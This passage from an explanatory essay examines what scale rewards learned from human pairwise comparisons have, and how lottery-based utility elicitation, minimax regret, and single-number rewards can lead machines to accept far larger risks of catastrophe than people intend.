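Correcting her answer wouldn't help either. If she accepts the gamble only when the cure is certain, p is 1, the chance of death has no weight, and the formula gives a utility of 1 however loss-averse she is. Two of the Rotterdam students refused to give up any years of life, so Lipman and colleagues had to leave them out of the analysis. An experimenter could still ask such people whether they accept the principle that some risk of death is small enough to take for a cure, show them their refusals, and let them revise either the principle or the refusals.

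## What scale does a reward learned from human comparisons have?

People who train chatbots usually show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better, rather than asking for an indifference probability. They build a numerical scale from many such choices and train the system to get a high average score on it. Averages make sense only on a cardinal scale, where the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. These questions contain no lotteries, so something else has to determine those sizes.

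### From choices to a training goal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of the method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the data, which removed any sign of incomplete preferences.

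The researchers then fitted a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, so that the clips people preferred tended to get higher scores. Meanwhile, a second program learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to behave in ways that scored well. Its new behaviour supplied more clips for people to compare.

Developers now use much the same procedure for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the standard approach as fitting a reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses, then training the language model to score highly on it. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but one of the best known, direct preference optimization, still assumes the same link between choices and rewards (Xing 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*).

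### What a 73% share is worth

That link is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that a person chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Turned round, the formula gives the difference in reward from the share of choices. If a share P of choices goes to A, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Two outputs that people choose equally often get the same reward. If people choose one output over another 73% of the time, its reward is higher by about 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, its reward is higher by about 2. The differences add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time.

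Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these predictions, so the zero is a free choice, as it is for utilities. The unit depends on what we assume about people's errors. In these predictions, a difference of 1 always means a share of 73%. But Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make slips even when one clip is far better. The predicted share then can't go above 95%, and the same choices imply different rewards.

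| Share choosing A over B | Difference in reward, Bradley–Terry | Difference if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 94% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | No finite value |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value |

The second and third columns differ by more than a change of units. The step from 88% to 94% is worth 0.8 under one assumption and 2.0 under the other, while the step from 50% to 73% is nearly the same under both.

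If some annotators are more careful than others, even the unit becomes arbitrary. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses a model that multiplies the difference in reward by each annotator's reliability. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability doesn't change the predictions, so the unit has to be set by convention, such as by rescaling the rewards until their typical size is 1.

### When everyone agrees

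Suppose ten annotators all choose A over B. If A's reward is 5 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model gives their ten choices a combined probability of about 93.5%. If it is 10 higher, the probability is about 99.95%. A larger difference always fits better, so no finite difference fits best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a best fit exists if every output has won at least one comparison against each of the others.

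In practice, engineers get a finite number by adding regularisation, a penalty on large values that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. A simple version subtracts c times the square of the difference in reward from the logarithm of the choices' probability. With ten unanimous choices, the fitted difference is 1.6 if c is 0.5, 3.4 if c is 0.05, and 5.2 if c is 0.005. The annotators' choices are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the value of c, which the engineer sets. Ceiling answers in a standard gamble have a similar problem, because the value an interviewer records for them depends on a rule someone chose beforehand.

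The same difficulty appears in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958), which studies utility scales based on how often a person chooses one option over another. Someone who always takes 6 cents over 5 cents will also always take $5,000 over nothing, so the scale would have to treat the extra cent as equal to the $5,000. Davidson and Marschak call this intuitively absurd, and their theory therefore excludes pairs in which a person always chooses the same option.

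Developers need to keep such pairs, because some of the most important comparisons are those on which everybody agrees. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value.

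Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. With a single comparison, the result for each pair is always unanimous. The reward model can estimate the share of comparisons that an answer would win only by pooling pairs that it treats as similar, so the rewards also depend on which pairs it pools.

### One wavering person or a hundred firm ones

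A 73% share for A can come from one person who picks A 73 times out of 100, or from 100 people of whom 73 always pick A and 27 always pick B. The difference in reward is 1 in both cases. It measures how reliably the one person tells the two outputs apart, but for the 100 people it measures the relative size of two groups whose members may have no doubt about their choice. The difference doesn't depend in either case on what risk anyone would take to get A instead of B.

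One person's wavering is hard even to observe. When Davidson and Marschak repeated pairs of bets in a pilot study, people almost always made the same choice again. The researchers suspected that people remembered their earlier answers, and in the main experiment they never showed anyone the same pair twice.

A share near 50% is ambiguous for another reason. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. A fluent answer with a subtle error might win half its comparisons against a correct one. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the two answers equal rewards, although the annotators would strongly prefer the correct answer if they noticed the error.

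### When the two scales would agree

Rewards from comparisons could still match utilities from lotteries if people's errors followed the right pattern. Dagsvik (2006) works out this pattern in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*. He restates continuity and independence for people who don't always make the same choice, so that "better" means "chosen more than half the time". He then adds an axiom that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula for choices between two options. Under these axioms, a lottery's reward must be an increasing function of its expected utility, but it can be any such function.

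Suppose two people both have utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 for the worst, middle and best of three outputs. The first person's rewards are five times the expected utility, so the outputs get 0, 2 and 5. The second person's rewards are five times the square root of the expected utility, so the outputs get 0, 3.2 and 5. In a standard gamble, both people would be indifferent between the middle output and a 40% chance of the best output with a 60% chance of the worst. But if we rescale their rewards to run from 0 to 1, the middle output gets a reward of 0.4 for the first person and 0.63 for the second.

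Davidson and Marschak describe a condition that could distinguish these two people. If the scales agree, an even chance of the best or worst output should lie halfway between them in reward. The person should therefore choose the lottery over the worst output as often as she chooses the best output over the lottery. The first person makes both choices 92% of the time. The second chooses the lottery over the worst output 97% of the time, but the best output over the lottery only 81% of the time. An experimenter could run this test on annotators by including a few lotteries among the outputs they compare.

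Dagsvik shows that the curve has to be a straight line if people also satisfy a stronger independence axiom. If someone chooses A over B at least as often as C over D, the axiom requires this to remain true after we mix all four with the same other lottery in the same proportion. This axiom implies his version of ordinary independence, and the Allais test gives good evidence that people violate ordinary independence. There is little reason to expect the two scales to match by chance.

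### One ranking, two decisions

The difference matters when a system has to take risks. Suppose a coding assistant can either leave a slow program alone (the middle outcome) or attempt a rewrite that has a 70% chance of making the program fast (the best) and otherwise breaks it (the worst). Two groups of annotators rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the groups differ in how much their members agree with each other.

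| | Chose best over middle | Chose middle over worst | Rewards of worst, middle, best | Middle when worst is 0 and best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 95% | 88% | 0, 2, 5 | 0.4 |
| Second group | 62% | 99% | 0, 4.5, 5 | 0.9 |

The rewrite is worth 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An assistant that maximises average reward should attempt it after training on the first group's choices, which value leaving the program alone at 0.4, but not after training on the second group's, which value it at 0.9. But neither group said whether a 30% chance of a broken program was acceptable. The first group might have agreed that fast programs are better simply because speed is easy to see.

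Unanimous choices make this worse. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer a bold medical answer to a cautious one, which gives a reward difference of 1, and all of them prefer the cautious answer to a dangerous one. If regularisation sets the second difference at 1.6, a system that maximises average reward will choose a gamble between the bold and dangerous answers over the cautious one if the chance of the dangerous answer is below 1/2.6, or 38%. If a different regularisation setting makes the second difference 3.4 or 5.2, the limit falls to 23% or 16%. Any finite difference implies that some risk of the dangerous answer is worth taking, even if every annotator would have refused all such risks.

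The scale also affects training when no gamble is involved. Developers usually penalise a system for departing from its starting behaviour. In Gölz and colleagues' version, training maximises the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the system's outputs have moved. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

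If A and B start out equally likely and λ is 1, a reward difference of 1 in favour of A raises its probability to 73%. A difference of 1.6 raises it to 83%, and one of 5.2 to 99.5%. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. Engineers can correct a badly chosen unit by adjusting λ, but they can't use a single λ to correct the relative sizes of the differences. If correcting the spelling and correcting the medical advice have the same reward, training will favour both equally.

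Training does make some answers worse to improve others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization. Training reduced the average loss (the quantity it minimises), but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

### What comparisons can and can't identify

Data identifies the rewards if only one set of rewards could have produced it, apart from the choice of zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed list of outputs, enough data will identify every reward up to an added constant if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the comparisons link all the outputs together. If annotators compare chat answers only with chat answers and code only with code, the data doesn't connect the two scales.

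Pukdee and colleagues examine the rewards learned when a developer draws the preferred response in each pair from a "good" generator and the rejected response, independently, from a "bad" one. The data then fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of how many times more often the good generator produces it than the bad one does. A response that the good generator produces three times as often gets a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. The scale in this case reflects how the developer built the dataset and need not involve the strength of anyone's preferences.

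When choices don't fit the model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, which can get even the ranking wrong. Xing constructs a case with three outputs in which the better output wins a majority of the choices in every pair, but the fitted rewards rank the best output second. In a similar example, suppose annotators choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, perhaps because A's advantage is hard to notice and C's flaw is obvious. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 104 times and B wins 121 times. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks outputs by total wins, so B comes first. Xing also found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in people's votes on chatbots at the website Chatbot Arena.

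More data from the same questions wouldn't solve the problem. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, choice percentages can't separate the rewards from how much attention people pay and which option they favour by default.

Disagreement between people causes a different loss. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a constant β. When β is 5, a user picks an output with utility 1 over an output with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

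Here is a numerical version of their main example. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users give output A a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and the rest 0.1. The minority almost always choose A, and the majority choose it only 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also evenly split, since each user values those outputs equally. A reward model would therefore score all the outputs the same, even though the average utility of A is 0.20 and that of any other output is 0.08.

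If each user makes only one comparison and there are many outputs, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning reaches this limit. It doesn't fit rewards at all, but looks for a mixture of outputs that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture allowed. Standard training with a reward model can do worse. When a limit also keeps the system close to its starting behaviour, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

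These are worst cases, and they depend on treating one user's 0-to-1 scale as comparable with another's. As β falls towards zero, the limit given by the formula falls to 1, which means no loss. This is surprising, because people with a small β choose almost at random. But they make fewer errors when more is at stake, so their errors reveal how much they care. When β is large, people make so few errors that their choices reveal little more than their ranking. Inferring strength of preference from errors works only if the noise has the form the model assumes.

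The same assumption explains an apparent conflict between two results. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best system from rankings of pairs of responses alone. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated choices by one person would reveal her utilities up to an added constant. The first result treats each choice as a fixed fact about which response is better, while the second relies on choices varying exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

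Asking annotators other kinds of questions can supply some of the missing information. According to the overview *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices can't identify how preferences vary among annotators, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response as having an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone don't determine both the average and the spread, but both can be recovered if annotators also judge whether each response clears two fixed thresholds.

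### The case for comparisons

The usual defence of using comparisons is that people can make them quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and about an hour of such answers was enough to teach complex new behaviours, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The researchers found that in some tasks comparisons were easier for people to give than scores, and just as useful. Standard gambles take much longer, and the German survey by Moolla and colleagues suggests that people repeat simple choices more reliably than numbers.

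A ranking is also enough for many purposes. If a chatbot writes ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, it will show the same answer under any scale with the right order. The sizes of the differences matter when the system must risk a bad result to get a better one, improve some answers at the expense of others, or serve people who disagree.

For those cases, the extra time needed to ask about strength of preference is a weaker objection than it seems. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first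 model was trained on the kind of answer used in the test.

The amounts distinguish a trivial correction from an important one. But nobody paid real money, and a stated price doesn't show how someone would choose between risky options. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility rises in proportion to money, but for someone who would rather have $5 than an even chance of $10, the prices and the lottery answers would give different scales.

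## What follows if lottery answers set a machine's goals?

Engineers who want a machine to weigh risks as people do could ask people lottery questions instead of inferring a scale from comparisons. Researchers have been designing advisory software around standard gambles since at least 2000. This software needs far fewer answers than a health survey because its questions cover only differences that could change its advice. But people can give it the same ceiling answers they give interviewers, and a machine that acts on those answers may take risks thousands of times larger than they would accept.

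### Choosing the next gamble

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) designed a system to advise pregnant women on tests for Down's syndrome. The more accurate of the two tests carried a higher risk of miscarriage. The model had 108 possible outcomes, such as a miscarriage caused by the test followed by an inability to conceive. Finding an exact indifference probability for each outcome would take far too long.

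The system uses earlier patients' utilities to estimate how likely each possible utility is for a new patient. It asks her one yes-or-no question about a gamble, rules out the utilities that don't fit her answer, and works out the best advice given the rest. The next gamble may concern a different outcome. The system stops asking when the expected loss from advising her without knowing her exact utilities is small enough.

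The system picks the question with the highest value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. In the earlier cancer drug example, an even chance of a partial response or progressive disease was worth 0.70, so a patient should take the drug only if stable disease is worth less than that to her. Suppose her utility for stable disease is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The average is 0.75, so without asking, the system would advise against the drug. The table shows what a single question about stable disease would be worth.

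| Chance of full health in the gamble | Chance that she takes the gamble | Average gain from then advising the drug | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The best question uses a probability of 70%, where taking the drug and declining it are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question always uses a probability at which two courses of action are equally good, so the system has to check only a limited number of probabilities.

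They tested the system on utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 women. It needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter rule for stopping. The average loss from imperfect advice was at most 0.04 with the looser rule and 0.015 with the stricter one, though the worst loss under the looser rule was 0.28. The probabilities in the questions were on average 0.21 away from the woman's indifference point, which is an advantage because people make the most mistakes close to that point. But the test treated the recorded utilities as correct and took every answer from them, so it couldn't measure how well the system handles mistaken answers.

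### Treating each answer as a bound

Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* also uses yes-or-no questions about gambles, but its system can recommend a decision without probabilities for the possible utilities. If a patient chooses stable disease over a gamble with a 60% chance of full health, but takes the gamble when the chance is 90%, then her utility for stable disease is between 0.60 and 0.90.

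The regret of a decision is the expected utility it loses compared with the best decision available. Declining the cancer drug loses at most 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which happens if stable disease is worth only 0.60. Taking the drug loses up to 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, if stable disease is worth 0.90. The system recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret, so it advises her to decline. If she then refuses the gamble at 70%, her utility for stable disease could still be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, but declining is best throughout that range. Its maximum regret is therefore zero, and the system can stop asking questions.

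Wang and Boutilier tested the method on simulated users who bid for three goods at once, with 27 possible combinations of bids. The maximum regret averaged less than 10% of the scale after 20 questions and about 4% after 40. The actual loss fell faster and was close to zero after 20 questions.

Bounds also work when there are far too many outcomes to list. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) considered a car-rental service with almost 62 billion combinations of features. They assumed a car's utility is a sum of contributions from small groups of features, which left 435 numbers to bound. With bounds on these numbers, a computer found the combination with the smallest maximum regret in about 15 seconds. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same kind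 of question to set rewards for a machine that acts in many steps. Each question is whether the reward for an action in a given situation is above some value. The paper notes that a standard gamble can replace this direct question about numbers.

None of these systems needs an exact indifference point. A bound requires only that someone who refuses a gamble would also refuse it at worse odds, and this follows from independence without continuity. The respondent who can't decide when the odds are between 75% and 85% still gives clear answers outside that range. Her indecision doesn't matter if the best advice is the same for every utility from 0.75 to 0.85.

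Indecision matters when the advice depends on which utility within the range is used. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating "I don't know" as a sign that the two options have nearly equal utilities. That is reasonable for someone torn between two similar cars, but less convincing for someone whose indecision spans ten percentage points in her risk of death.

Bounds also don't solve the problem of inconsistent answers. Boutilier and colleagues don't consider users with inconsistent preferences, and they point out that their strategies never ask a question that could get an inconsistent answer. This reduces the number of questions but removes the only check for inconsistency. In Morrison's road-injury survey, more than half the people gave the same injury a higher value in a chained gamble than in a direct one. A system that never asked a second question about the same injury would use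 the first value it got.

### Learning caution from behaviour

A machine could also learn how people treat risk by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and most versions assume the person cares only about the average reward. If someone chooses a certain €30 over an even chance of €100 or nothing, these versions can account for the choice only by assigning €100 less than twice the reward of €30.

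Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate what a person wants from how she treats risk. A Markov decision process is a model of a task with several steps, in which each action earns a reward and affects the chances of what happens next. In their model, the person behaves so as to maximise the average of

U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H),

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step and U is a utility curve for the total. A straight line means that she is neutral about risk, and a curve that flattens out means that she is cautious. If nothing in the task is left to chance, U has no effect on her behaviour, so nobody could learn it by watching her.

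In the model, her caution can depend on what she has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have €1,000, but to take the sure €50 if they have nothing.

They assume that the rewards are known and try to infer only U. Behaviour in one environment is usually not enough to determine it. For example, if €100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a person who prefers €30 to an even chance of €100 reveals only that her utility for €30 is between 0.5 and 1, as she would by answering a yes-or-no lottery question. If it is 0.55, she would prefer a 70% chance of €100 to the €30, but if it is 0.95, she would still take the €30.

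Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly but predict different behaviour once the chances or the rewards change. They also prove that observing the person's best behaviour in every possible environment would identify U exactly. Nobody can collect that much data, but a few well-chosen environments would narrow the range of possible utilities. They describe how Cheng and colleagues design new environments for this purpose, much as Chajewska and colleagues choose the next gamble.

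### Fifteen people and their standard gambles

Lazzati and Metelli compared the two sources of information, behaviour and lottery answers, in the same people. They asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a five-step game with imaginary money. The game has four levels, and players start on the second lowest. At each step they can do one of three things:

- stay and collect the level's payment, which is €0, €30, €100 or €500
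- collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level
- collect twice the payment, with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level from any but the lowest.

Each person said what they would do at various levels, steps and amounts already won. Ten of the 15 let the amount already won affect their choice, which the usual models don't allow.

The participants also answered eight standard gambles. Each was a choice between a certain sum, from €10 to €2,000, and a lottery that paid either €5,000 or nothing. Joining each person's eight answers with straight lines gave that person's utility curve.

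The researchers then checked how well four curves fitted the choices in the game. For each curve, they calculated what share of the maximum expected utility a participant's choices would lose if that curve were theirs. A smaller loss means a better fit.

| Utility curve | Average share lost |
|---|---|
| Proportional to money (neutral about risk) | 28% |
| Square root of money (cautious) | 13% |
| Square of money (risk-seeking) | 45% |
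| The participant's own standard gambles | 22% |

The curves from the participants' own standard gambles fitted better than risk neutrality for ten people and worse for three. But the square root, which is the same curve for everyone, beat the personal curves for 12 of the 15. Lazzati and Metelli write that it beat all of them, but their figures contain clear exceptions, including one participant whose standard gambles lost only 2% while the square root lost 25%.

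They suggest that people can't apply the utilities from a single gamble to a five-step game, and that the square root may happen to suit this simple game. Distorted answers could also contribute. €100 has a utility of 0.14 on the square-root curve, but someone with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights would answer about 0.06 in the standard gamble.

All four curves fitted two of the participants almost perfectly, so their choices revealed practically nothing about their attitude to risk. The study used 15 colleagues and imaginary money, so it can't settle which source of information is better, but it does give a reason to doubt that standard gambles alone would predict how people want a machine to behave over many steps.

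### When 0.99 is far too low

In the game, the worst result was winning nothing. Errors in the recorded utilities matter much more when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

Suppose an analyst asks a person what risk of catastrophe she would accept for some improvement in her life. She refuses every risk he offers, down to 1%, and he records a utility of 0.99 for her life as it is. A machine using this figure then finds a plan that brings the improvement with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. The plan has an expected utility of 0.995, so the machine carries it out. If her true limit was one in a million, the machine has taken 5,000 times the risk she would accept.

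The recorded utility was wrong by less than 0.01, which in a survey of treatments would change the value of a ten-year cure by only a tenth of a quality-adjusted life year. But the risk that the machine accepts depends on how far the utility is from 1. That distance should have been 0.000001, and the analyst recorded one 10,000 times larger.

He could instead record the refusals halfway between 0.99 and 1, as some surveys do, but the machine would then accept any risk below 0.5%. If he recorded them as 1, it would take no risk for the improvement, but it would also assign the improvement no value and make no effort to bring it about safely.

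A mistake of this size grows quickly if the machine makes many such decisions. The table assumes that the risks are independent.

| Number of decisions | Chance of catastrophe at 0.5% each | Chance of catastrophe at one in a million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Planning the whole series in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each improvement adds another 0.01 to her utility, and a catastrophe brings it down to 0 and ends the series. As the improvements build up, she has more to lose, so a machine that maximises expected utility eventually stops gambling. But it accepts up to 100 gambles first, with a 39% chance of catastrophe along the way, even though the person would have refused the first one.

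A system with many users has the same problem even if it decides only once for each of them. If a million people each face a separate 0.5% risk, about 5,000 of them will suffer a catastrophe. At the limit of one in a million, the expected number is one.

### Bounds don't remove the ceiling

A system that uses bounds would record the refusal accurately, as a utility somewhere from 0.99 to 1. But minimising the maximum regret can still go wrong. If the machine accepts the 0.5% risk, its maximum regret is 1 − 0.995 = 0.005, which occurs when the true utility is 1. If it declines, its maximum regret is 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005, which occurs when the true utility is 0.99. Because the two are equal, the rule doesn't determine whether the machine takes the risk.

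It would also have little reason to ask more questions, because a maximum regret of 0.005 looks very small. Wang and Boutilier's simulated bidders still had a maximum regret of about 4% after 40 questions. That is a good result when the worst outcome is a lost auction, but the same guarantee would allow a plan with a needless 4% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe were the worst outcome.

The obvious solution is to ask about smaller risks. Going from 1% to one in a million in tenfold steps takes only four more questions, as in Cooper and colleagues' survey. This would remove most of the error for people with an ordinary limit in that range. However, their answers could still depend on how the odds were written, as answers did in the Murcia experiment.

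More questions wouldn't help with someone who refuses every risk on principle. Each refusal raises the lower bound on her utility, from 0.99 to 0.999 and so on, but no number describes her preferences, just as none did for the woman with hay fever.

### Continuity and the single reward

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, even if nobody is asked about a lottery. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) set out the requirements that goals must meet for this claim to be true, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

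*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) summarises the result that a reward function matching a person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. These are completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. The last requires, roughly, that delaying two possible futures by putting the same experience before each changes the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, γ. This lets the machine add up rewards from different times.

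Continuity means that a designer can't use a finite reward to express "never". Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for completing a task, 0 for doing nothing and −M for causing a catastrophe. If a plan has a risk p of catastrophe and otherwise completes the task, the machine prefers it to doing nothing when

(1 − p) × 1 − p × M > 0, or p < 1/(1 + M).

With a penalty of 99, the machine accepts any risk of catastrophe below 1%, and with a penalty of 999,999, any risk below one in a million. A designer who chooses the penalty M has in effect answered a standard gamble by giving doing nothing a utility of M/(1 + M), on a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for success. A designer who picks 100 because it looks large has set the limit at about 1%, perhaps without noticing.

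In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study what happens without the continuity axiom. They build on Hausner's lists of numbers and identify a condition under which a machine needs a reward made of two numbers, in order of priority. Such a machine could follow the preferences of the woman who puts survival before everything else, which no machine with a single-number reward could do.

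### Limits, priorities and ranges

An engineer who doesn't trust the number 0.99 has several alternatives. The simplest is a hard constraint, which rules out some options whatever their benefits. Boutilier and colleagues use such constraints for facts about the market, such as the fact that no luxury saloon has a four-cylinder engine. A system can satisfy that kind of constraint exactly, but it can't satisfy a ban on all risk of catastrophe, because every plan carries some risk, including doing nothing.

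The constraint therefore needs a limit above zero, such as one in a million, and somebody still has to choose it. A sharp limit also has the odd effect of allowing a plan with a risk of 0.99 in a million for a trivial benefit while forbidding one with a risk of 1.01 in a million, however much good it would do.

A limit of this kind violates independence too. Suppose plan A has a large benefit and a risk of 0.9 in a million, and plan B has a smaller benefit and practically no risk. The machine chooses A. Now suppose a third plan, with a risk of two in a million, has an even chance of replacing whichever plan the machine chooses. The total risk is 1.45 in a million with A and one in a million with B, so the machine has to switch to B.

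A limit on the risk of each decision also doesn't restrict how many decisions the machine may make. An engineer could cap the total risk over the machine's working life at, say, one in a thousand. To use that total well, the machine should take risks where each unit of risk brings the greatest benefit. It would then behave as if a unit of risk were worth a certain amount of benefit, which is the trade-off the constraint was supposed to avoid.

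A machine with a lexicographic objective that puts safety first would have the same problem as the woman who puts survival before everything else, which is that ties almost never occur. If it estimated risks to ten decimal places, it would always choose the plan with the lowest estimated risk, even if the difference was much smaller than the likely error in its estimates.

Treating small differences in risk as ties leads to circular preferences. Suppose the machine ignores any difference of up to one in a million and must choose between these plans.

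| Plan | Risk of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 in a million | 1 |
| B | 1.0 in a million | 2 |
| C | 1.8 in a million | 3 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because the risks in each pair count as equal and the preferred option has the larger benefit. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 1.6 in a million, which is too much to count as equal. The engineer could avoid this circle by sorting risks into fixed bands, but the edge of each band would act like a hard limit.

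Strict priorities work better when the first objective concerns the machine's own actions. A coding assistant either has permission to delete a file or doesn't, and it will usually have many ways to finish a job without deleting anything. These options tie exactly on the first objective, so the assistant can use the second to choose among them. The priority is still not absolute if the machine can be wrong about whether it has permission.

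The machine could also keep the whole range of possible utilities and take a risk only if the plan is better for every utility in the range. This applies Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's approach to incomplete preferences to a machine's uncertainty about what someone wants. The person who refused a 1% risk has a utility from 0.99 to 1, so the machine would take no risk for the improvement. If she later accepted a risk of one in ten million, the machine could take risks up to that size. Its limit would be the largest risk she has accepted, whereas the analyst's rule set it at the smallest risk she had refused.

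The table compares the methods for a person who has refused every risk down to 1% and has said nothing about smaller ones.

| Method | 0.5% risk | Risk of one in ten million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility of 0.99 | Accepts | Accepts | Treats the smallest risk offered as her limit |
| Smallest maximum regret, utility from 0.99 to 1 | No preference | Accepts | Treats small differences in utility as unimportant |
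| Every utility from 0.99 to 1 must agree | Refuses | Refuses | Needs a default option |
| Hard limit of one in a million | Refuses | Accepts | Somebody must choose the limit |
| Safety first | Refuses | Refuses | Ignores other benefits unless risks are equal |

Requiring every utility to agree is the best of these for a machine that can ask more questions, because the machine takes only risks that the person's answers support. But this works only when there is a sensible default. If leaving things alone is also dangerous, the utilities may disagree about every option, and the machine takes a risk even by refusing to act.

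### Should preferences be the goal at all?

A more basic criticism of all these methods is that people's preferences, at least in the form the axioms require, are the wrong thing to give a machine. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent goals that someone can't compare or measure on a common scale. The paper recommends that designers learn what the five axioms require, so that they know what they give up when they write a reward function.

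Lottery answers also record preferences without the reasons for them. One respondent may refuse a 0.5% risk because she has young children, and another because she thinks nobody should make such a choice for other people. Their answers would give the same utility, but the first might change her mind when her children grow up, and the second might gladly take the risk if it affected only her. A machine given only that number would treat the two respondents the same way in every later decision.

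The second respondent's reason matters especially for a machine that acts on behalf of many people, because such a machine is in a policymaker's position. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, people were more cautious about risks of death when they chose for society than when they chose for themselves. So the engineer must first decide whether to ask people to choose for themselves or for society. That decision depends on what role the machine should have and who should be allowed to set its limits, so a preference can't settle it.

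The usual reply is that somebody has to set a trade-off in any case. Suppose an engineer told a medical system to follow the standards of a good doctor, without giving it utilities. It would still have to recommend or reject an operation with a 0.5% risk of death, and either decision implies a judgement about whether the patient's illness is bad enough to justify that risk. If nobody chooses the trade-off deliberately, it will come from a penalty that someone picked because it looked large, or from the regularisation setting in a reward model.

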